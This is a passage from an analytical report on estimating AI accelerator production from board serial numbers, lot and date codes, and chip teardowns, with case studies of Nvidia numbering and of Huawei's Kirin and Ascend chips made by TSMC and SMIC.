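The board's serial number is the easiest unit mark for an outsider to read. Nvidia (2023) tells customers that every Nvidia GPU has a visible printed serial number, on a label that also has a barcode. Its guide to finding the number also covers the A800 and H800, which were versions for the Chinese market. The nvidia-smi program, which comes with Nvidia's driver, shows the same number, and some Dell, HPE and Lenovo servers list it on the web page that administrators use to manage the machine. Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi describes the number as globally unique and unchangeable.

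Neither document explains the digits. But the guide prints six different serial numbers as examples, and NMRbox, which provides computers to scientists, publishes another on a status page for one of its machines. All seven have thirteen digits, and in each of them the fourth to seventh digits can be read as a week and a year:

| Serial number, with spaces added | Where it appears | Apparent date |
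|---|---|---|
| 032 0319 000555 | Tesla T4 accelerator at NMRbox | week 3 of 2019 |
| 032 1719 078904 | Example record for an A100 baseboard and a GPU | week 17 of 2019 |
| 156 5019 031035 | Example computer with three GPUs | week 50 of 2019 |
| 156 0220 011008 | Same computer | week 2 of 2020 |
| 156 0220 012233 | Same computer | week 2 of 2020 |
| 133 4520 030199 | Example with a single GPU | week 45 of 2020 |
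| 000 2622 210000 | Example H100 | week 26 of 2022 |

The pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the digits were arbitrary, only about half of the pairs would be possible week numbers, and all seven would be possible only about once in 85 times. The year digits would hardly ever all fall between 19 and 22. The H100's number also fits its record, which nvidia-smi produced in August 2022, about two months after the apparent date.

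In one example, the serial number seems to come from April 2019, but Nvidia's guide gives a production date of April 2021. The record may be invented, because it lists the same serial number for a baseboard and a GPU, which are separate products.

If the reading is correct, the thirteen-digit number as a whole does not run in chronological order, because the week comes before the year. The card from December 2019 therefore has a higher number than the two from January 2020. Putting the three numbers from that computer into the standard formula would give an estimate of about two trillion GPUs made by Nvidia.

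Only the last six digits could be a counter, and there is no public evidence that they are. On the two cards from the same week, these digits are 011008 and 012233. They could belong to a series that restarts every week or one that runs all year, or some of the digits might identify a factory or production line. The meaning of the first three digits is also unclear. They are 032 on both the T4 and the A100 example, so they may not identify the model, although an invented record is poor evidence of that.

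An analyst could test these possibilities with a few dozen serial numbers from one model. If the last digits count units within a week, they should start low each week and be spread fairly evenly up to a weekly maximum. The analyst could also check the apparent weeks against package date codes.

The part number is more useful for telling models apart. Nvidia's *Jetson EEPROM Layout*, which describes the memory chip on the company's small computer boards, says the part number field is for asset tracking. The part number begins with 699, followed by a digit for the class of board and a four-digit number for the module. The module number is 3701 for the AGX Orin but 3767 for both the Orin NX and the Orin Nano, so an analyst would need other information to tell those two apart.

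### What hobbyists have worked out from gaming cards

Gaming cards are numbered differently because other companies make most of them. In the forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, one user looked through published nvidia-smi output and found that the program always reported the serial number of GeForce gaming cards as "N/A". The user pointed out that Nvidia would have to coordinate serial numbers among several manufacturers to make them unique. According to Nvidia's *Product Warranties*, those companies also handle the warranties on the cards they sell, so they have their own reasons to number the cards.

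EVGA, a former maker of Nvidia gaming cards, used sixteen-digit serial numbers. According to a customer with the username Sphericube (2019), in *Another dead RTX 2080ti FTW3*, the digits give the year, product type, factory, warranty length, part number and region of sale, followed by a five-digit sequence. If this is right, the numbers contain a counter, but an analyst would have to know whether the sequence restarts with each factory, region or product.

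In *Decoding EVGA Serial number*, another customer, ssateneth (2019), explains the digits, having worked out some alone and learned others from EVGA's staff. The first two are described as the year of manufacture or remanufacture. If EVGA gave refurbished cards new numbers, an estimate based on serial numbers would count some cards twice. An administrator removed the sample serial numbers from the post, so readers cannot use them to check the interpretation.

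Neither account directly covers data-center accelerators, which Nvidia numbers itself or through its assemblers, but they show that customers can decode a numbering system from cards they own, much as the London analysts did with tires.

### Servers and network cards

MiTAC's *HOWTO CHECK PRODUCTION DATE VIA SERIAL NUMBER* explains every part of the serial numbers on the company's barebone servers, which it sells without some of the main components. Each twelve-character serial number contains a vendor code, a letter for the year (P for 2025 and Q for 2026), a product code, the production week and a "sequential production number from 0001 to 9999".

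MiTAC does not explain when the sequence restarts. With only four digits, it may well restart every week for each product. In that case, if an analyst found a server numbered 0310, MiTAC must have made at least 310 of that product in the week the server was made. This would not give a count of accelerators, because customers can install different ones in a barebone server and MiTAC is only one of many server makers.

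Network cards also carry potentially useful numbers. Nvidia labels its network cards with a serial number and network addresses, which for Ethernet are MAC addresses. Manufacturers get MAC addresses from the engineering association IEEE in blocks of up to about 17 million, which resemble the bands of chassis numbers on German tanks. But the same cards also go into servers without accelerators, so even a perfect count would give only an upper limit on the number of cards used with accelerators. The labels also show a country of manufacture, though Nvidia warns that it may make the same card in other countries.

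### Identifiers that only software reports

Besides the serial number, nvidia-smi reports two identifiers for each GPU. The UUID is a string of 32 hexadecimal digits that, according to Nvidia's manual, does not correspond to any physical label on the board. The Per Device Identifier (PDI) is a 64-bit value. Nvidia describes both as unique but does not explain how it generates them or whether they follow production order.

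The UUID of the T4 at NMRbox begins ffc2f284, and the rest does not visibly resemble the card's serial number, though one example cannot rule out a hidden pattern. There are so many possible UUIDs that a manufacturer can assign them in any order without using one twice, so an analyst should not expect to find a production count in them. The PDI is as long as the old Tegra identifier and might contain a lot number and a wafer number, but this is speculation.

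AMD's Linux driver also provides a unique ID for its GPUs. AMD engineers discussed adding a UUID in the email thread *drm/amdgpu*. Nieto (2021), one of the AMD participants, noted that the serial number has no relation to the UUID under virtualization, which lets several customers use separate virtual computers on one physical machine. Nieto also suggested that the code for each chip family should generate the unique ID, so its form may differ between families.

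Renting accelerators in the cloud may be the cheapest way for an outsider to collect identifiers. A customer who rents a whole machine can often run nvidia-smi, which reports GPU identifiers. On a virtual machine, the identifiers may belong to the virtual device, and the cloud company may decide which ones its customers see.

The program can also report the serial number of the chassis that holds a GPU, along with its slot and tray. An analyst could use these to identify GPUs from the same rack, which should not count as independent finds, even when the GPUs' own serial numbers don't reveal the connection. According to the manual, several GPUs on one board may also share a serial number, so counting serial numbers could give the number of boards instead of GPUs.

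Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend accelerators are harder for outsiders to study. Google runs most of its TPUs in its own data centers and rents time on them to customers, so few people outside the company can inspect a board. Google, Huawei and AMD do not seem to have published keys to the serial numbers on their accelerators.

### Why producers mark their products

Serial numbers help data centers find broken parts. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article describes a server with ten Nvidia cards, one of which causes memory errors but looks undamaged. The technician finds the serial number in the error report, searches the server's hardware list for it, and learns which slot holds the faulty card. The UUID would also work, but Dell finds the serial number easier to search for.

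Manufacturers use serial numbers to check that a broken card is theirs and how old it is before replacing it under warranty. If many cards fail in the same way, serial numbers and lot codes help manufacturers find the faulty batch and recall the rest of it. Serial numbers can also help detect counterfeits, because a duplicate number, or one the manufacturer never issued, is a sign of a fake.

Customers also check serial numbers for bad batches. On the Swiss shop page *ASUS GeForce RTX 2080 Ti ROG Strix O11G Gaming (11 GB)*, the user peixotterafael asked whether the card came from a faulty first batch and whether its serial number began with 0323. If Nvidia's pattern applies to this number, the fourth digit would mean the card was made between weeks 30 and 39. That would fit a first batch, since the RTX 2080 Ti went on sale in September 2018.

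A producer that stopped marking its accelerators would make repairs, warranty claims and recalls much harder for itself and its customers. But these uses require only that the numbers be unique, not consecutive, as long as the producer has a database linking each number to its factory records. German tire firms chose date codes that their staff could read from the tire itself, whereas a modern manufacturer can look up a random number in seconds. Scrambling the numbers would therefore burden a producer much less than removing them.

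The table compares the main marks on the points that matter most for estimating output. Its entries on the order of board serial numbers are based on the seven examples above.

| Mark | Can an outsider read it? | Does it follow production order? | Does it separate one model from another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering on the die | Only with a laboratory | No, it is the same on every unit | It separates designs, but not products that use the same die |
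| Fused identifier | Only if software shows it, and possibly in hashed form | Not known; older Tegra chips store a lot code that might | Yes on older Tegra chips; not public for data-center accelerators |
| Text on the package | Yes, after removing the cooler | The date code does, by week, but it does not count units | Usually, by the chip's name |
| Nvidia board serial number | Yes, from the label or software | Not as a whole; it probably contains a week and year and may contain a counter | Not known |
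| Board part number | Yes, from software and often a label | No | Yes |
| MiTAC server serial number | Yes, from the label | Yes, it contains a year, a week and a sequence | It separates servers, but not the accelerators inside |
| UUID and PDI | Yes, with access to the machine | No evidence that they do | No evidence that they do |

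## What markings and teardowns have shown about Huawei's chips

Laboratories study Huawei's chips in much the same way as the London analysts worked. Huawei says little about who makes its processors or how many it receives, so outsiders buy its products, take them apart and examine the marks and the silicon. They have mostly wanted to know who made a chip, because that shows whether American export controls are working. Those controls forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei in mid-September 2020. Huawei's main alternative is SMIC, the largest chip manufacturer in mainland China, which cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines.

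### One date code on two processors

At the end of August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an unexpectedly advanced processor, the Kirin 9000S. The chip's package markings included "2035-CN". PhoneArena's *Tipster says 7nm Kirin 9000s made by SMIC is really 5nm Kirin* describes how RGcloudS, a user of X, interpreted this mark. If 2035 means week 35 of 2020, the chip left the packaging plant between 24 and 30 August 2020, about two weeks before TSMC had to stop deliveries to Huawei. RGcloudS concluded that the 9000S was a renamed Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made in 2020. RGcloudS also calculated that Huawei could have stockpiled 142 million Kirin 9000-series chips in three months.

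RGcloudS also argued that SMIC could not have made the chip, mistakenly believing that SMIC's older lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, could not produce even a 7 nm chip. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC's older machines are perfectly capable of 7 nm work.

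The physical structure of the Kirin 9000s did not match the date marked on the chip. Each fab's process has its own transistor dimensions and stack of wiring layers, so a laboratory can identify a chip's maker by comparing it with chips of known origin. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* identifies the process as SMIC's second 7 nm version, N+2. The die measures 10.50 by 10.23 millimeters and has thirteen metal layers, twelve of copper and one of aluminum.

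A die is made before it is packaged, so an accurate package date is the latest possible date for the silicon inside. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* puts the start of SMIC's 7 nm production in July 2021, almost a year after the apparent date on the phone chip. The digits are therefore either not a date or a false one. Huawei may have carelessly reused the text from an older chip, or it may have wanted to hide when SMIC made the new one, and the evidence fits both explanations.

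In December 2023 Huawei released a laptop, the Qingyun L540, with a processor called the Kirin 9006C. Huawei described it as a 5 nm chip, which led to speculation that SMIC had advanced by another generation, but TSMC had made the chip. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* reports that the die had the same wiring layers and process as the Kirin 9000, and gives week 35 of 2020 as the packaging date. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's 5nm Kirin 9006C laptop chip was reportedly produced by TSMC*, the package text was "Hi36A0C GFCV101 JTBFB2U7Q2 2035-CN". The phone chip's marking had the same last part, but the theory that it was also an old TSMC chip had proved wrong.

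TechInsights had good reason to find the date on the laptop chip plausible, but Huawei had put the same date on a phone chip for which it was impossible, which makes the laptop chip's date less credible. The die itself can be dated only roughly. If Huawei got it directly from TSMC, it did so by mid-September 2020, but a packaging plant could have mounted it on any later day.

There is better evidence for what the letters "CN" mean. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000 and Kirin 9006C Processors* finds the same TSMC die in the Kirin 9000, packaged in Taiwan, and the Kirin 9006C, packaged in China. Tom's Hardware reports that the Kirin 9000's date is followed by "TW". The country letters therefore refer to the packaging plant, and "CN" on the laptop's chip did not mean that a Chinese fab had made it.

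### Design codes that cover two manufacturers

The first part of the package text is a design code, and even this turned out to be a poor guide to who made the chip:

| Processor | Design code | Manufacturer and process |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000 (2020) | Hi36A0 GFCV101 | TSMC, 5 nm |
| Kirin 9006C (2023 laptop) | Hi36A0C GFCV101 | TSMC, 5 nm |
| Kirin 9000S (2023 phone) | Hi36A0 GFCV120 | SMIC, 7 nm (N+2) |
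| Kirin 9010 (2024 phone) | Hi36A0 GFCV121 | SMIC, 7 nm (N+2) |
| Kirin 9020 (2024 phone) | Hi36C0 GFCV110 | SMIC, 7 nm (N+2) |

The model number Hi36A0 appears on chips from both companies. In iFixit's *Huawei's Kirin 9010 Is a Reality Check for China's Semiconductor Ambitions*, an industry expert calls it unusual for the 9010 to share a model number with the 9000S, since a new chip normally gets its own. Huawei gave the Kirin 9020 a new number, but the process stayed the same. Sohail reports in *Huawei Uses SMIC's 7nm Process For The New Kirin 9020* that TechInsights measured the same minimum features and wiring as in the 9000S, on a die about 15% larger than the 9010's.

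An analyst who treated every Hi36A0 chip as one product would have counted stockpiled Taiwanese chips as current Chinese output. The revision code after "Hi36A0" distinguishes the two groups in these five cases, but nobody could have known that before a laboratory examined the silicon.

### TSMC dies in the Ascend accelerators

Until autumn 2024, observers assumed that SMIC made the Ascend 910B, Huawei's main AI accelerator at the time. Then TechInsights bought a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card and ground down the processor to look at its structure. The laboratory recognized TSMC's technology, according to heise online's *Surprise*. TSMC and Huawei replied that they had done no business with each other since September 2020, and Huawei also denied ever launching the 910B.

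heise online considered three explanations. Huawei could have used dies that it had stored since 2020, as it had for the laptop. TSMC could still have been making chips for Huawei, directly or through another company. Or SMIC could have copied TSMC's process more closely than anyone expected. The difference between the first two mattered a great deal, because only the second would break the export controls, but a process identification could not settle it. TSMC's 7 nm process was already in use before the ban, so the process alone did not date the die.

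The Taipei Times (2024), citing Reuters, reports that TSMC notified the American government after learning of the finding and halted shipments to a client at about the same time. Later reports linked the die to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. Sophgo said it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove it had no connection to Huawei. But an unnamed Taiwanese official told the New York Times that the chips had ended up with Huawei, according to CSIS.

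TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had received the next model, the Ascend 910C, and completed its first analyses. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TSMC had made the dies, that the high-bandwidth memory was of an older generation, and that the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix had also supplied components. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, not a more recent product, and that it had since stopped making and selling these chips.

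If TSMC is right, the dies in accelerators that the laboratory examined in summer 2025 were at least ten months old. Huawei could have stored a TSMC die for a year or more before using it, so the die puts only a loose limit on when Huawei assembled the accelerator. The dated parts in a captured tank gave a tighter limit on when the tank was built.

In early 2025 Shilov argued that the die TSMC had made was that of the original Ascend 910 from 2019, that SMIC had made the 910B and 910C, and that the 910C contained only one computing die. TechInsights' later teardown disproves the claim that TSMC had no involvement in the 910C, at least for the samples it opened. The number of dies TSMC delivered is the same whether the die is closer to the 910 or the 910B.

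### What the first teardown set in motion

The US Commerce Department responded quickly to the 2024 finding by ordering TSMC to halt shipments of advanced AI chips to China, according to *Further Chip Restrictions on China*. TSMC told Alibaba, Baidu and other customers that it would stop making their most advanced designs from 13 November 2024. Designs at 7 nm and below now needed US government permission. In January 2025, the government put Sophgo on its trade blacklist, according to Verdict, and issued the Foundry Rule, which allows advanced production for approved chip designers instead of blocking known offenders.

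In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC might face a fine of more than $1 billion (Claims Journal, 2025). The Commerce Department had taken no official action at that point, but Notebookcheck later described the fine as already imposed.

Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reports that TechInsights had taken apart "at least one" of the accelerators. The investigation could start from one device, without a representative sample, because a single TSMC die in a Huawei product that was supposed to contain none gave TSMC a design to look for in its own records.

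### Where the published quantities came from

Several researchers have published figures for the number of dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC. None of these figures is a serial-number estimate.

CSIS gives a figure of more than two million, citing unnamed government officials. It adds the caveat "if true" and does not explain how the officials knew. They may well have got the number from TSMC, which had reported the matter to Washington and could count the wafers it had made for the order. In that case the figure is good evidence, but it is a producer's own count, reported second-hand.

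Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND gave a higher figure in the Reuters report. He said TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching the design Sophgo ordered, and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. Because he counted all dies of that design, his figure for Huawei also depends on Sophgo not having kept a significant number or sold them elsewhere.

The third figure, 2.9 million dies, appeared eight days later in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) write that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, and that the resulting dies are enough for 800,000 of the 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C, which has two dies. Those chips would use all 2.9 million dies, leaving no allowance for any that fail in packaging.

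The number of dies that $500 million would buy depends on the wafer price and the yield. If TSMC charged $10,000 per wafer, a figure used only for illustration, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. At CSIS's estimate of roughly 80 dies per wafer, these would hold about four million dies. According to CSIS, about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. At that yield, Huawei would have received about 1.7 million defect-free dies. To receive 2.9 million usable dies, it would have needed a yield of 72.5%, which is possible for a process that had matured for several years, especially if Huawei accepted dies with small defects.

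The $500 million may not be independent either. Export rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a fine of $1 billion implies sales of at least $500 million. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* notes that the fine seemed to reveal the volume. Patel and his co-authors mention the fine in the same passage as their figure, so they may have derived the figure from it, though they could also have had their own sources. CSIS also thanks Heim for comments on its drafts. The three published figures between two and three million therefore confirm each other less strongly than three separate measurements would.

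Estimates of finished accelerators rest on other kinds of evidence. In a September 2025 article, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and projected 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. They based the shipment figures on their own data and attributed the limit on output to the supply of memory. Huawei and its suppliers had collected 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Samsung had delivered seven million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of an American ban and its enforcement. Estimating output from memory is closer to the way the London analysts counted the wheels of the Panther, because it starts from a component that other companies make, and Samsung's exports leave traces outside Huawei's control.

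CSIS also estimated how many Ascend dies SMIC could produce. If SMIC devoted 50,000 wafers a month to the Ascend, they would hold four million dies. At the 20% yield that industry sources reported to CSIS, 800,000 of those would work. The Financial Times had reported a yield of about 40%, which would double the number of working dies, but CSIS suspects that the newspaper's sources also counted dies that work with reduced performance. Teardowns cannot show which yield is right, because dies that fail at the factory never reach a product.

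### How much a few samples can show

Patel and his co-authors wrote in April 2025 that the American government, TechInsights and others had acquired 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. They took this as support for their view that TSMC had made the vast majority. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of samples, which they do not give. By the calculation behind the 95% range for serial numbers, five random samples would only rule out a TSMC share below 55%. Twenty would rule out a share below 86%, and one would only rule out a share below 5%. If the laboratories bought their samples through the same few dealers, these limits would be lower.

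The published totals suggest that only TSMC dies turned up because TSMC's deliveries could have covered nearly all the chips shipped. Each 910B has one die and each 910C has two, so the shipments that SemiAnalysis gives for 2024 and 2025 needed about two million dies, plus those lost in packaging. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, and Huawei to store many of those dies for lack of memory. If that forecast was right, a very large part of China's output was in storage, where teardowns could not find it. The V-1 analysts had the opposite problem, since they saw the numbers on components but could not tell how many components were lying unused.

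Later teardowns have mostly answered questions about manufacturing technology. SMIC had not published its plans for processes beyond N+2, and observers disagreed about which process it had used for Huawei's 2025 flagship phone. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) identified a new process called N+3, which its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* describes as a scaled-down version of the 7 nm process that still falls well short of commercial 5 nm. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis opened its own laboratory and chose the Kirin 9030 as its first subject, which makes errors by either laboratory easier to catch. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* (James, 2026) reports a spacing of 32.5 nanometers between the finest wires and a transistor density 38% below that of Intel's 18A process.

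Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the hardware reviewer Geekerwan has since taken apart the Kirin 9050 Pro, in which Huawei stacks parts of the processor on top of one another. These are all phone processors. The measurements describe the chips' design and manufacturing process but don't indicate how many Huawei made.

Teardowns of a few new Ascends could still test one claim about quantity. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up its TSMC dies within nine months, or by about June 2026. If accelerators assembled well after that date still contained TSMC dies, then the stock was larger than they thought, Huawei was using it more slowly, or TSMC wafers were still reaching Huawei through another company, a rumor that SemiAnalysis mentioned in April 2025 but could not verify. The test requires knowing when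 Huawei assembled each accelerator, and the mark "2035-CN" suggests that the package is not a reliable source for that date.

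## Estimating AI chip output from a sample of accelerators

Laboratories have examined the silicon inside accelerators to find out who made them. In principle, the serial and lot numbers on accelerators could also be used to estimate how many exist. A worked example can show how accurate such an estimate would be if the producer hid nothing. Its serial and lot numbers are illustrative because no producer has published how it numbers its accelerators. The rates for converting lots into chips come from published estimates where possible.

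### A series that counts units

Suppose a producer numbers every module of one accelerator model in a single series that starts at 1. An analyst obtains 20 modules, each from a different server, and the highest serial number is 930,000. The standard formula gives 930,000 × (1 + 1/20) − 1, or about 976,000 modules. The typical error is about 47,000, and the 95% range runs from 930,000 to about 1.08 million.

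As in the steel example, outside knowledge would mostly help at the upper end of the estimate. With a flat prior, there is a 25% chance that the producer has made more than a million modules. If the analyst learned that memory suppliers had delivered enough for only a million, that would rule this out, but the median estimate would fall only slightly, from about 965,000 to 953,000.

Unused numbers would make the estimate too high, as they did for German tanks. A producer might number its boards before the final test and scrap the ones that fail, or reserve a block of numbers for a factory that never uses them all. If 10% of the numbers in the example went unused, output would be about 879,000, with a 95% range from 837,000 to 972,000. The uncorrected estimate of 976,000 is above this range.

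The analyst might not notice the missing numbers. If the producer skipped the last ten numbers in every hundred, none of them would appear in the sample. But even if the producer had used every number, a sample of 20 would contain none of those ten about 12% of the time. The analyst would need 29 modules to reduce that chance below 5%. A single unused block of 98,000 numbers would be harder to spot, because the widest gap in a random sample of 20 from this series averages about 170,000. Scrapped boards would leave no pattern, so the analyst would need to know the producer's failure rate.

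The estimate also relies heavily on the maximum, so one misread digit there could ruin it. O'Neill gives a formula that uses a lower number from the sample instead. For the second-highest of 20, the formula multiplies that number by 21/19 and subtracts one. If the second-highest number in the example were 890,000, the estimate would be about 984,000, which is close enough to 976,000 to suggest that the analyst had read the maximum correctly. This version has a typical error of 7%, compared with 5% for the standard formula.

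### A series that counts lots

If the modules have no usable unit number, the analyst might be able to estimate the number of lots instead. Suppose the fab numbers the lots of this accelerator's die in order from 1, and the highest lot number among the 20 samples is 950. The formula gives about 997 lots, with a 95% range from 950 to about 1,100.

To convert lots into chips, the analyst needs to know how many working dies each lot provides. A lot of 25 wafers with 60 dies each contains 1,500 dies, of which 750 work at a yield of 50% and 1,200 at 80%. Epoch AI considers yields of 50% to 85% typical of advanced processes, but TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) cites a Mizuho Securities estimate of about 30% for the Ascend 910C.

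| Yield | Good dies per lot | Good dies from 997 lots | Accelerators with two dies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 450 | 449,000 | 224,000 |
| 50% | 750 | 748,000 | 374,000 |
| 65% | 975 | 972,000 | 486,000 |
| 80% | 1,200 | 1,196,000 | 598,000 |

Uncertainty about yield therefore contributes much more error than uncertainty about the number of lots. If every yield from 50% to 80% is equally likely, yield alone causes a typical error of about 13%, compared with 5% from the lot count, and the two combine to 14%. Even a perfect lot count based on thousands of sampled chips would only reduce the error to about 13%.

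The number of dies per wafer is easier to find, because it can be calculated from the size of the die, which a laboratory can measure. If the outer 3 millimeters of a 12-inch wafer are unusable, as Epoch AI assumes, the wafer has room for about 60 dies of slightly over 800 square millimeters. The number changes with each design. According to Epoch AI, Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimeters in the Ascend 910C to two of about 400 in the Ascend 950, probably to improve the yield. By the same calculation, a wafer holds about 77 of the larger dies or 137 of the smaller ones.

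Smaller dies also fail less often. If defects are scattered evenly over the wafer and half of the larger dies work, about two-thirds of the smaller ones should. A lot would contain about 2,260 good dies instead of 960. An analyst who kept using the old conversion for the new chip would miss more than half of its output.

If the modules have both unit numbers and lot numbers, the analyst can check the two estimates by dividing one by the other. In the example, 976,000 modules from 997 lots is about 980 per lot. For an accelerator with one die, that means 65% of the dies on the wafers ended up in finished modules, which is plausible. A result of 8% or 120% would mean the analyst had misunderstood at least one of the two series.

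### When the fab's lot numbers cover all its customers

A large fab makes chips for many companies and may number all their lots in a single series. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, together used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025.

Suppose the accelerator in the example accounts for 12% of its fab's lots. Its 997 lots would be scattered among about 8,300, and the highest lot number in a sample of 20 would typically be around 7,900. An analyst who did not know the fab had other customers would estimate 8,300 lots, or 8.1 million good dies at a yield of 65%, which is more than eight times the true number.

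The analyst could correct for this by multiplying by the accelerator's share of the fab's wafers, but that share is itself an estimate. Epoch AI derives such shares partly from company revenue, so a count that used them would no longer be independent of the sales figures.

Numbers from packaging plants would cause a smaller error, since the same four designers used over 90% of advanced packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone accounted for 58.5% of packaging in 2025 but only 7.4% of advanced logic wafers. If the lots at each stage were equal in size, attributing every number to Nvidia would overstate its output by a factor of about 1.7 for packaging and 13.5 for wafers.

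Capture-recapture would avoid the problem, because it does not depend on the order of the lot numbers. Twenty accelerators form 190 pairs. If the product comes from 997 lots of equal size, each pair has about one chance in a thousand of sharing a lot, so the sample would probably contain no matches. A sample of 140 would form nearly 10,000 pairs and contain about ten matches, enough for an estimate with a typical error of about 30%. Other customers' lots would not affect this estimate, because the analyst samples only one product. But accelerators from the same server often share a lot, so sampling several from one server would add matches and make the estimate too low.

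### From a running total to quarterly output

With date codes, the analyst can also estimate a single quarter's output. Suppose 20 modules have date codes from the third quarter of 2025, and their serial numbers run from 618,000 to 922,000. The formula for a series with an unknown start gives 304,000 × 21/19 − 1, or about 336,000 modules for the quarter, with a typical error of 7%.

If the numbers restart every week, as the last digits of Nvidia's serial numbers might, the quarter consists of 13 series. With one module from each week, the analyst could double each number to estimate that week's output, then add up the estimates. Each weekly estimate would typically be off by 58%, but the errors would partly cancel, leaving the quarterly total off by about 16%. If output was the same every week, the analyst could treat all 13 numbers as one sample from the same range, which would cut the error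 to about 7%. But if output was rising, the highest number would probably come from one of the busiest weeks, and the estimate would be too high.

Date codes and sales reports also refer to different moments. With Epoch AI's lag of eight weeks between packaging and shipment, the accelerators that a company sells from July to September would have entered packaging between early May and early August. If production is steady, only 5/13 of the packages started in a quarter ship before it ends. In the example, if the date codes mark the start of packaging, 129,000 of the 336,000 would ship in the third quarter and 207,000 in the fourth.

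The gap would be longer for a date on the die itself. Epoch AI counts ten weeks from wafer completion to shipment in one analysis and 16 weeks from die fabrication in another, but the 16 weeks probably include some of the fab's work on the wafer.

It is also unclear whether a package's date code refers to the start or the end of packaging. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's advanced packaging capacity grew from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 66,000 at the end of 2025. At that rate of growth, dating output eight weeks too early or too late would change a quarterly figure by about 8%, slightly more than the sampling error in the example.

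Unsold stock makes the delays much longer for some chips. Nvidia reportedly had H200s in stock at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's rough assumption is that Nvidia had finished 37% of them by the end of June.

Unsold chips can also make the estimate too low. When the United States restricted sales of the H20, Nvidia's accelerator for China, in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off inventory that Epoch AI estimates at 600,000 to 700,000 units, almost two quarters' worth of sales. A sample from customers would include none of these chips. If they had the highest serial numbers in the series, the estimate would be too low by nearly the number written off. If Nvidia had later sold H20s with higher numbers, the sample maximum would have risen and the estimate would have included the unsold chips.

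### Dies and finished accelerators

A lot series gives an estimate of dies, so the analyst also needs to know whether the producer could turn them all into accelerators. At a yield of 65%, the 997 lots in the example provide enough dies for 486,000 accelerators with two dies each. If each accelerator also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the producer needs 3.9 million stacks. With only three million, it can finish at most 375,000 accelerators, and the estimate based on dies is 30% too high. The V-1 analysts made the same kind of error when they counted components.

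Either packaging or memory can limit output, depending on the period. Epoch AI estimates that the four large designers used 98% to 99% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, but only about 85% later in 2025. By then memory had become the tighter constraint. Packaging losses are smaller. Epoch AI estimates a yield of 95% to 99% for the older packaging process and a somewhat lower yield for the newer one, which Nvidia uses for Blackwell.

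Huawei could make far more dies than it can use in accelerators. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that it could make about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with the memory it was likely to have, but more than five million if memory were not a limit. On that forecast, if Huawei made dies at full capacity, an estimate based only on dies would overstate its accelerator output by a factor of about 17.

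The supply of high-bandwidth memory is not a reliable upper limit either, because a producer can redesign its chips to use a different kind of memory. Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 includes 750,000 units of the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses slower memory that is easier to get. An analyst who divided Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory by the amount per chip would have missed half of this output.

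Serial numbers on boards avoid most of these problems. The assembler mounts a package on a board after the package has its dies and memory, so a board number usually corresponds to a nearly complete accelerator. Dies waiting for memory have no board numbers.

### Where the samples would come from

The example assumed that every module was equally likely to reach the analyst. No real source of accelerators comes close to this.

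New purchases can include the latest products, but they are expensive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold four million accelerators of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for $100 billion, or about $25,000 each. Twenty would cost about $500,000 at that price. Most H100s come in servers of eight, which cost about $35,000 per accelerator in the price listings that Epoch AI collected. Buying 20 servers to obtain 20 independent observations would cost about $5.6 million.

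An ordinary buyer can also get only the chips that reach the open market. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers 20–37% of the H100s Nvidia had made by late 2024, and a much smaller share of Google's TPUs and other companies' custom chips. These companies keep most of their custom chips, so a buyer could get hardly any. If a producer reserves a separate series for its largest customers, open-market purchases will miss that series entirely.

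Resale markets sell mostly older units, so estimates of current output based on them tend to be too low. Date codes partly solve this by letting the analyst estimate output up to an earlier date instead. By late 2026, accelerators made in early 2024 have had time to reach the secondhand market, so resold units might be adequate for estimating output up to early 2024. This would not help with chips whose owners never resell them.

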